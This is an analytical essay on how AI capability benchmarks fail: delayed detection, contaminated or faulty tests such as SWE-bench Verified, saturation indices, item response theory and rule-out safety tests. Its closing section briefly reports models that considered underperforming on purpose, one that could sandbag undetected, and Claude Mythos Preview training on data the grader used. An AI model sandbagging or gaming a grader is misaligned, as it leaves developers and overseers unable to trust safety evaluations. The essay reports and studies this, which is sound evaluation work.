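Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 through better elicitation halves the mean delay, as does testing twice as often. Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024. If the longer interval raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean delay would stay the same. If q was already above two thirds, even perfect elicitation could not make up for the longer wait. Anthropic had other reasons to want better tests, and it has since replaced that schedule.

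The values of q here are illustrations, and some of the assumptions are clearly wrong.

- Runs are not independent. Evaluators tend to reuse the same harness, so an ability that it missed in January will probably be missed again in July. Suppose half of all abilities are easy to elicit (q = 0.9) and half are hard (q = 0.1). The average q is still 0.5, but with 180 days between runs the mean delay is about 910 days instead of 270. A harness that can never bring out the ability leaves the pass hidden for good.
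- Abilities often arrive with a new version, and developers test major versions at release. The initial wait then disappears, and the mean delay falls to T(1/q − 1), or 180 days in the example. Snapshots that nobody tests on arrival get no such benefit.
- The chance of success rises over time as people find better prompts and developers release stronger models. This shortens the delay until somebody sees the ability in some model, though it does nothing to establish which model had it first.
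- Evaluators do not always keep going. If they drop the benchmark, or the developer withdraws the model, nobody may ever record the pass.

The formula also leaves out the time between a successful run and its publication. Because of the second of these assumptions, it overestimates the delay for flagship models with thorough release tests. For a skill outside the usual tests, the delay is probably longer than the formula predicts.

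### Whether an earlier model could already do it

During a 270-day delay, a developer working at OpenAI's recent pace could release three more major versions. The model in use when someone first elicits the ability tends to get the credit, even if an earlier model had it.

Erik Hoel raised this problem in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, after OpenAI announced in 2026 that an unnamed internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerned how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Hoel accepted that the result was historic but doubted that it showed the new model was more capable, because OpenAI had not shown that its older models would have failed at the same problem.

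The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas, and asked it to develop one. Hoel read the exchange and thought these hints were minimal. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel wondered whether ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.3 could also have done it, since some version must have been incapable of it and nobody knows which. He sees the same problem in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, whose leading example of a newly discovered security flaw turned out to be reproducible with existing models.

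Hoel probably understates how much the hints helped. Mathematicians had mostly expected the conjecture to be true, so learning that a disproof existed pointed the model in the right direction. Ma also knew from OpenAI's announcement which of the many open Erdős problems was worth the effort. Ma's result shows that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could find the construction with that help, but not whether it would have done so without it. Hoel is right, though, that a success by the newest model is little evidence about older models that nobody tried.

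A re-run could settle most of this. Evaluators would give each older version the same prompt and harness as the new model, without the hint or web access, and use only versions whose training data end before the announcement. They would run each one many times and report success rates. If an older model failed 100 out of 100 attempts, its true success rate would very likely be below 3%, and a new model that succeeded 40 times would be a clear advance. If the older model succeeded 10 times, it could already find the proof, and the new model would be finding it four times as often, which is roughly what Brown described. A second set of runs with Ma's hint would measure how much the hint helped.

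The re-run should also cover every problem OpenAI tried, including those the new model failed. Testing only the solved problem favours the new model, because its success is the reason anyone chose that problem. An older model might have solved some of the problems the new one failed.

This kind of check has a deadline. Developers withdraw old models, and any model trained after the announcement may have seen the proof.

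## How to tell a real pass from a leaked or faulty test

A model can reproduce a proof or benchmark answer it saw in training without being able to work it out itself, so contamination is a possible explanation whenever a score rises suddenly. Tuning is a milder problem, in which a developer trains the model on similar items or on the required answer format, but not on the test items themselves. The test may also be faulty, with a wrong answer key or a grader that accepts bad work or rejects good work. And a model can sometimes get the score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers in a file the testers left accessible.

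Leaks, tuning and lenient graders inflate scores. Wrong answer keys and overly strict graders mostly lower them, so they are more likely to hide a real pass than produce a false one. These faults can also help expose leaks, because a model that scores higher than a faulty test should allow may have learned the faults.

### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Wrong answer keys lower a test's ceiling, as they did on FrontierMath. If a test has wrong keys for 6% of its questions, a perfect solver scores about 94%. In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong, a model's score is

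(1 − e)p + eq

where p is its success rate on the sound questions and q is how often its answer matches the key on the faulty ones. For the perfect solver, p = 1 and q = 0.

Suppose a model scores 97% on this test. Even if it got every correctly keyed question right, it must also have matched at least half of the 6% of answers that are wrong in the key, because 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97. It may have made the same mistakes as the question writers, which is plausible if the errors are common misconceptions, but otherwise it has probably seen the answer key.

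### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must fix the bug. Evaluators then run tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with older tests to check that nothing else broke. The model never sees the tests and must pass all of them.

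SWE-bench used tests that each project's programmers had written to check their own fixes, so many tests were unfair to anyone who solved the problem differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI discarded any task that even one of them found seriously flawed. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since the code was public.

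The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9% in 2025, then took six months to reach 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

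The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One report described a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

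If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would solve 418 of the 500, or about 84%. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess the name that a test requires.

OpenAI also had evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

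OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some bug reports or fixes word for word, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and could have revealed them, a second model checked the worst cases for leaks and people reviewed them. The examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much it raised the models' scores.

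OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks but labels it "Flawed" on its benchmark page.

Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 470 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* quotes a commenter who had not been sure that such a score was possible. The model may have remembered the fixes or inferred from the surrounding code which names the maintainers would have chosen, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call tasks impossible. Any mixture of these could explain the score.

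### Graders that accept wrong answers

OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so it could find tests that were too strict but had little chance of finding tests that were too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for lenient tests by writing plausible but wrong fixes that passed them, then added tests to catch those fixes. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and retested the fixes that the 30 best agents had submitted. Of 11,041 fixes that had passed, 2,184 failed, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to slides on *SWE-ABS* (2026), all 30 agents changed rank.

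Stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues themselves found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but similar ones may have survived, so the 62.2% figure could be somewhat too low. An agent's score on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably counts some wrong fixes and misses some correct ones, and nobody knows how closely these errors cancel out.

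OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks, as the replacement, but it had the same problem. A day after the recommendation, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its writer had already told the maintainers and received no reply.

OpenAI did its own audit of the benchmark after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, confirmed by a researcher, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The engineers thought lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, could reject correct work, which puts the ceiling near 75%, below the best score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. One broken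 task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two.

### Searching for leaks and discounting the leaked items

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data, which only the developer can do for most leading models. Searches for matching text also miss paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which rephrased test items got past text-matching filters, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level.

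Outsiders can check for a leak by trying to get a model to recite the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave test questions to four base models, which continue text and have not yet been trained as assistants, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. None of this was in the prompt, so it is close to proof that the test was in the training data. A failure to recite the test is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because the researchers counted only complete, word-for-word matches.

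They then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The last column below gives ERNIE's approximate success rate on the items it did not recite, calculated from the other columns.

| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
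|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100%, on about six problems |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

Marking the recited items wrong assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of them, which is too harsh for school arithmetic. Dropping them is too generous, because the model may have memorised other items without reciting them exactly. ERNIE scores 17% on GSM8K by the first method and 86% by the second, so the test can no longer measure its arithmetic with much precision. When few items have leaked, as with DeepSeek, the choice of method hardly matters.

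Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company checked Claude Mythos Preview for memorised answers. Another Claude model compared each submitted fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it. It looked for signs such as identical comments and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the models it compared showed signs of memorisation.

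At Anthropic's reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro, so most of the improvement remained. The filter can't detect a fix that the model remembered but wrote in its own way. Anthropic also noticed a pattern in the scores consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

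*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, so hard ones keep most of the valid signal. That is probably right for exams whose hard questions come from specialists who keep them private, but it doesn't hold for SWE-bench, where the fixes for easy and hard bugs are equally public.

### New items and altered items

A model cannot have memorized test questions that were written after its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event. It also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than the adjustment predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent university-run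 tournament.

Newly written test items may not be new to a model. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME were already online in a similar form, though mostly easier ones. Items also don't stay new for long. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, while the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4%, but GPT-5 came out in August, six months after the exam. New items don't rule out tuning either. *Benchmark Contamination* describes models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

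Altered test items can help show whether a model's score depends on familiarity with the originals. MaxxBench, created by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Added requirements may also make the tasks harder, so familiarity probably explains only part of the drop. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, which they could not have memorised in that form.

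Anthropic got the opposite result on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had found most of the questions and answers in its training data, so it rewrote 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions. Memorisation therefore probably did little to raise the original scores, though the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect. Anthropic left another test with images, MMMU-Pro, out of the document because many of its images were in the training data and few of its questions were suitable for rewriting.

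### A second test, and reading the transcripts

An ability should also show up on a different test of the same skill. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on internal programming benchmarks that are in no training data, which is good evidence if true, but outsiders can't run them. (Secrecy guards against leaks, although Akhtar and colleagues found that it does little to delay saturation.)

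Published comparisons of a model's scores on two tests are hard to interpret when the second test is harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* took this as a sign that contaminated tests had inflated such models' scores. But the best model scored only 70% on DeepSWE, and a weak model can drop to zero on long tasks without any leak. The comparison is more informative when two models improve by similar amounts on one test but by very different amounts on the other, or when gains shrink on an unfamiliar test, as they did between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness.

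Transcripts sometimes contain direct evidence of recall. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts at Terminal-Bench, its output included rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. They found no such attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 kept applying an old rule even after the testers edited the task to contradict it. In the rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an automatic judge found possible cases on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi-K3.

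Individual examples can mislead, and they are much weaker evidence than the difference between the two versions. In one, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests required for a choral piece, but those ranges are fairly standard and the model could have learned them from a textbook.

Expert readers can also find bad work behind a correct answer. The graders who marked olympiad proofs for MathArena noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a proof, which a check against an answer key would miss. A clean transcript is weaker evidence of a real pass than a flawed one is of a faulty pass, because a model can remember a fix without mentioning it.

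### When the evidence is good enough

The best evidence that a model has an ability is its score on private test items written after its training data ended, compared with a human baseline on the same items. The test also needs enough items. If experts average 55% and the model scores 70% on 100 items, the standard error of the model's score is about 4.6 points, so it is clearly ahead. With 30 items, the standard error is 8.4 points, and the lead could be luck.

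Experts should then read a random sample of the successes. If graders were accepting wrong answers as often as Yu and colleagues found, the chance of all 30 sampled successes being sound would be about 1 in 800. Reading a sample of the failures as well shows how much the test's own faults lower the score. Altering some items would help rule out tuning, which new items alone can't do.

Evaluators often have no new private items, but they can combine three weaker checks: filtering out memorised items, testing on altered versions, and running a second test of the same skill. If the improvement holds up in all three, it is probably real, but its size remains uncertain. The evidence for Mythos Preview's programming ability is close to this standard, since its lead remained after filtering on three benchmarks and the company's internal tests gave consistent results. This evidence supports the claim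 that it programs considerably better than Claude Opus 4.6, but not that it can fix 93.9% of the bugs a Python project is likely to have.

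## How to measure whether a benchmark still separates models

A model can score 95% on a sound test without cheating and still be impossible to rank against one that scores 94%. To find out how common this is, Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation into an index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard.

### The saturation index step by step

1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅.
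2. Replace the number of items, n, with an "effective size" of √n, so that a test with 400 items counts as having 20.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the two scores: SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n).
4. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. Convert R to an index between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. The bands for S are very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

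Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. If the formula uses 20 items, the standard error of the gap is 7.8 points, so R is 0.39 and S is 0.86, which is "high" saturation. If it uses all 400, the standard error is 1.7 points, so R is 1.72 and S is 0.05, which is "low". The gap is less than 1.96 standard errors in both cases, so it isn't significant at the 95% level even when S is in the low range.

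Using the square root of n is a compromise. The benchmarks in the study have between a few dozen and several hundred thousand items, and with the full n the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and almost no measured saturation. But there is no theoretical reason to choose the square root, and the choice strongly affects the index. Akhtar and colleagues published five worked cases, and the last two columns below compare their index with the full-n version.

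| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Gap in ordinary standard errors (full n) | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly refreshed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 817 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
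| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated in the study, but its first- and fifth-ranked models are nearly three ordinary standard errors apart, so its scores would still help a user choose between those two.

Using the full n would not fix the index, because its bands would then be wrong. If five equally able models took the same test and their errors were independent, the best and worst scores would differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average, by chance alone. That gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark that could not separate the models would usually fall in the "low" band.

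Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on all 60 of their benchmarks. When the full n replaced its square root, 11 of them (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The full n always gives a lower index, so the other 49 must have moved down. They write that most changes were between neighbouring bands, but three of the five cases above drop by two bands or more. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is closer to saturation, but poor for counting how many are saturated.

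### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks score 0.7 or above, and 14 of those score at least 0.9. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is based on this count. It applies to text-only tests, most of which appeared in at least five developers' reports, and to the models on the leaderboards at the time. Ulurmak and Kurban also read it as a finding about a group of models from a particular time, not about any particular score.

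Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were at 0.7 or above, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests. But older tests were also written for weaker models, and a single snapshot of leaderboards can't separate these explanations.

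Larger test sets had lower saturation, which makes statistical sense because more items make small differences easier to detect. But part of the result comes from the formula itself. Scores of 95% and 92% give a saturation index of 0.86 on 400 items and 0.48 on 10,000, so larger benchmarks would appear less saturated even if the leaderboards were identical.

Adding items doesn't reduce every kind of noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks graded by another language model. If the judge favors one model's style, that model gains on every item, and the advantage doesn't average out. Suppose each judge's bias typically shifts a model's score by 1 point. With one judge, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 2.8 points, however many items the benchmark had. With four judges, it would be about 1.4 points.

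The study found no visible benefit from keeping the test set private. Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "myth busting" in their conference slides, which overstates the evidence. The sample has 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anything from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small would probably look much the same whether privacy halved the rate of saturation or had no effect. Secrecy plausibly does little once developers know what kind of question to expect, as happened with the puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, but the study did not measure this.

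Several other supposed safeguards against saturation also made little difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones (31 and 28 benchmarks, respectively). Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests were the most encouraging, as they were less saturated than others of similar age, but Akhtar and colleagues treat this result cautiously because age and authorship overlap in their sample.

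### Telling saturation from stagnation

The index measures only how close together the top models are. The study takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%. The 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which scores have stagnated without nearing the maximum.

The formula even favours stagnation, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and the same gap therefore produces a higher index in the middle of the scale. On 400 items, scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.86, while 50% and 47% give 0.96. LiveBench has the highest index of the five cases, at 0.99, with top scores of only about 79%.

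An evaluator can tell the two states apart by having experts review the items that every leading model fails. If most of these are sound and solvable, models still have room to improve and the benchmark has stagnated. If most have wrong answers or impossible requirements, the models have reached the real ceiling. This review takes much more work than calculating an index, which is probably why the study didn't attempt it for 60 benchmarks.

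A benchmark can appear saturated and then separate the leading models again, as SWE-bench Verified did in 2026. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles scores for 34 models from ten companies up to March 2026. The top five on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of one another, at around 80%. OpenAI's audit had implied a ceiling of about 84%, so it was reasonable to think the benchmark was saturated. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 93.9%, although leaks may explain part of the new gap.

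Amin proposes a rule for when to move to another benchmark. It divides the range of scores among the top five models on the old test by the same models' range on a newer one. If the ratio is below 0.2, the old test no longer separates models. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified were 9.1 points apart on GPQA, which gives SWE-bench Verified a ratio of 0.14 relative to GPQA. The same models were 26.4 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam.

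Amin picked the five models by their SWE-bench Verified scores. The top five models on any test will be close together on that test, and usually further apart on a test that played no part in choosing them. The five best GPQA scores in Amin's table are within 4 points of one another. Using that range raises the ratio to at least 0.33, well above the threshold for switching. The rule also doesn't account for the number of items, so a 5-point range counts the same on 50 questions as on 5,000. Epoch AI counted GPQA as saturated later in the year, so switching to it would not have helped for long.

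### How much one answer reveals

Item response theory gives a more precise account of what a benchmark loses as scores rise. If P is a model's chance of answering an item correctly on the IRT curve, the information in that item is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula to choose test items. Information is highest when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, which makes P 50% and I equal to 0.25a². At 95% correct, I is 0.0475a², or 19% of the maximum. At 99% it is 4%. An evaluator already expects a strong model to get an easy question right, so the answer adds little.

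The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Measuring a model that gets 95% of items right therefore takes about 5.3 times as many items as measuring one that gets half right, for the same precision.

This is why a benchmark can be useless for comparing the best models and still be good for comparing weaker ones. The table uses a hypothetical benchmark of 400 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. In each row, the second model is half a unit of ability better than the first.

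| Abilities of the two models | Expected scores | Gap in standard errors | Information per item for the weaker model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 50% and 62% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 2 and 2.5 | 88% and 92% | 2.1 | 42% |
| 3 and 3.5 | 95% and 97% | 1.3 | 18% |
| 4 and 4.5 | 98% and 99% | 0.8 | 7% |

Separating the first pair at the 95% level would take about 125 items, the third pair about 860, and the last about 2,200. A developer of small models that run on phones could therefore keep using a test that is useless for ranking the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests averaging the information over the range of abilities the evaluator cares about and dividing by the number of items, so that a long test doesn't look better just because it is long.

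Real benchmarks have items of many difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) treats a benchmark's score as a weighted average over difficulty, where the choice of items sets the weights. Suppose two models both get 98% of easy items right, but one solves 60% of hard items and the other 30%. If 5% of the items are hard, their total scores are 96.1% and 94.6%, which are too close to tell apart on 400 items. If half the items were hard, the gap would be 15 points.

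Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty for 25 benchmarks. In ten of them, spreading the items evenly across the difficulty range would require moving each item by an average of at least a tenth of that range. They also looked for gaps, or stretches of difficulty with no items. They proved that if a model improves only within a gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement however many times evaluators repeat the test, because repetition adds no items there. They propose filling the gaps with rewritten versions of existing questions. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

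Sun and colleagues defend an even spread of difficulty as the neutral choice for someone who doesn't know where models will differ. An evaluator who wants to compare this month's five best models should instead put most of the items near their ability, where each answer carries the most information. Such a test will separate them sharply but saturate quickly as models improve. A test with a wide spread of difficulty lasts longer but needs more items to detect the same difference. A benchmark with no large gaps in difficulty can also still be too easy, because Sun and colleagues measure difficulty relative to each benchmark's own items.

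### Whether there are enough models to estimate difficulty

All of this depends on good estimates of a and of item difficulty, which come from fitting the curve to the answers of many test-takers. A school exam may have hundreds of thousands of pupils and fifty questions, while an AI benchmark often has thousands of questions and a few dozen models, many of them related.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, generated artificial results with known abilities and difficulties, based on six real benchmarks, and checked whether four common estimation tools could recover them. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when their abilities were skewed or clustered.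 Models cluster at the top when a benchmark saturates, so item response theory is likely to be least reliable when evaluators most need it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about precision, since even a few hundred distinct models are a small sample by the standards of human testing.

In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the estimated information was close to zero for a large share of items, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Ranking models on the 50 items with the highest estimated information agreed slightly less well with the full benchmark than ranking them on 50 random items did (0.780 against 0.788, where 1 is perfect agreement).

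Item response models have worked much better on safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted them to eight safety benchmarks using results from 192 language models. For several benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the answers so far, were enough to estimate the full score. But the study had far more language models than most, and safety benchmarks record things like how readily a model refuses requests, on which even leading models may differ widely. The result is therefore compatible with the failures elsewhere, and it is weak evidence that ten items could rank the best programming models.

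Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks, which is a concern. However, they chose models with very different abilities, ran each up to 32 times per item, and found similar difficulties when they left out any one model. Their simpler version of the curve also requires estimating only each item's difficulty, not its discrimination. Their results are probably broadly right about which benchmarks have many easy questions, but the size of any particular gap is less certain.

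Even a well-fitted statistical model measures something different from the percentage of correct answers. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different items, because some items count for more. Neither number is wrong, but switching a leaderboard from one to the other can reorder the models without any new test results.

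### Comparing two models item by item

An evaluator who only wants to know whether one model beats another can count the items that only one of them solves, without estimating difficulty. Items that both solve or both fail don't help show which is better.

In the earlier example, the models that score 95% and 92% on 400 items fail 20 and 32 of them. If 12 of these failures are on the same items, the better model alone fails 8 and the weaker model alone fails 20. If the models were equally good, each of these 28 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 4% of the time. Comparing the models item by item therefore makes the difference significant at the 95% level, although the same scores were only 1.72 standard errors apart when treated as separate samples.

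The benefit of comparing results item by item depends on how many failures the two models share. If they had none in common, they would disagree on 52 items, split 32 to 20, and the difference would not be significant. Leading models often fail the same hard or faulty items, so the item-by-item test will usually be more sensitive than a comparison of total scores. It requires the results for every item, which a leaderboard that lists only total scores doesn't provide.

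## What happens when a safety test can no longer rule out a danger

An evaluator who can no longer rank models on one benchmark can switch to another. A developer that used low scores as part of its case that a model is safe has a harder problem, because once models score high, it needs other evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached this point in 2026.

### Why a failure is better evidence than a pass

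A rule-out test is a safety test in which developers take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. The test task has to be easier than the dangerous one and necessary for it. For example, Anthropic has a set of small research tasks, based partly on its own past projects, and reasons that a model that can't do most of them could not replace an entry-level researcher. A model that can do them might still be a poor replacement, because a researcher also has to plan weeks of work and decide what matters.

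Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would fail an easier test only 5% of the time, and a model without it would fail half the time. Failing the test lowers the estimate to about 2%, and passing raises it to about 32%. If models improve until 95% of those without the ability also pass, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%, and the evaluator still doesn't know how far the model's abilities go.

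A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers elicited its best performance. Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of low-level code 190-fold in Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours, so the model passed the 40-hour mark only in the experimental harness.

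Faulty tests can also understate a model's ability. In June 2026 Anthropic found that one of its tests, in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model, had been running on whatever processor was available. On fixed hardware, the scores of three recent models rose by 43% to 59%. The older Claude Opus 4's score rose from a 3.0-fold speed-up to 3.95-fold, just under the 4-fold threshold.

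A model may also underperform on purpose. Anthropic tests biology skills on a version without safety training, to avoid refusals. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected. This makes a failed test somewhat weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, though it doesn't show that the model held back in its real safety tests.

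Leaks and cheating make a model look more capable than it is, so they won't lead a developer to rule out a danger that exists. In one of Anthropic's research tests, for example, Claude Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained on it.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on Cybench, one of the company's main hacking tests. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges in this public set, which come from security competitions. The model solved 93% of them on a single attempt, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5, and solved every one at least once in 30 attempts. The second result is weaker than it sounds, since a model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts.

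Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests and that the company could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That was true of Cybench but not of CyberGym, which could still measure progress. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on it, and Mythos Preview scored 83% two months later.

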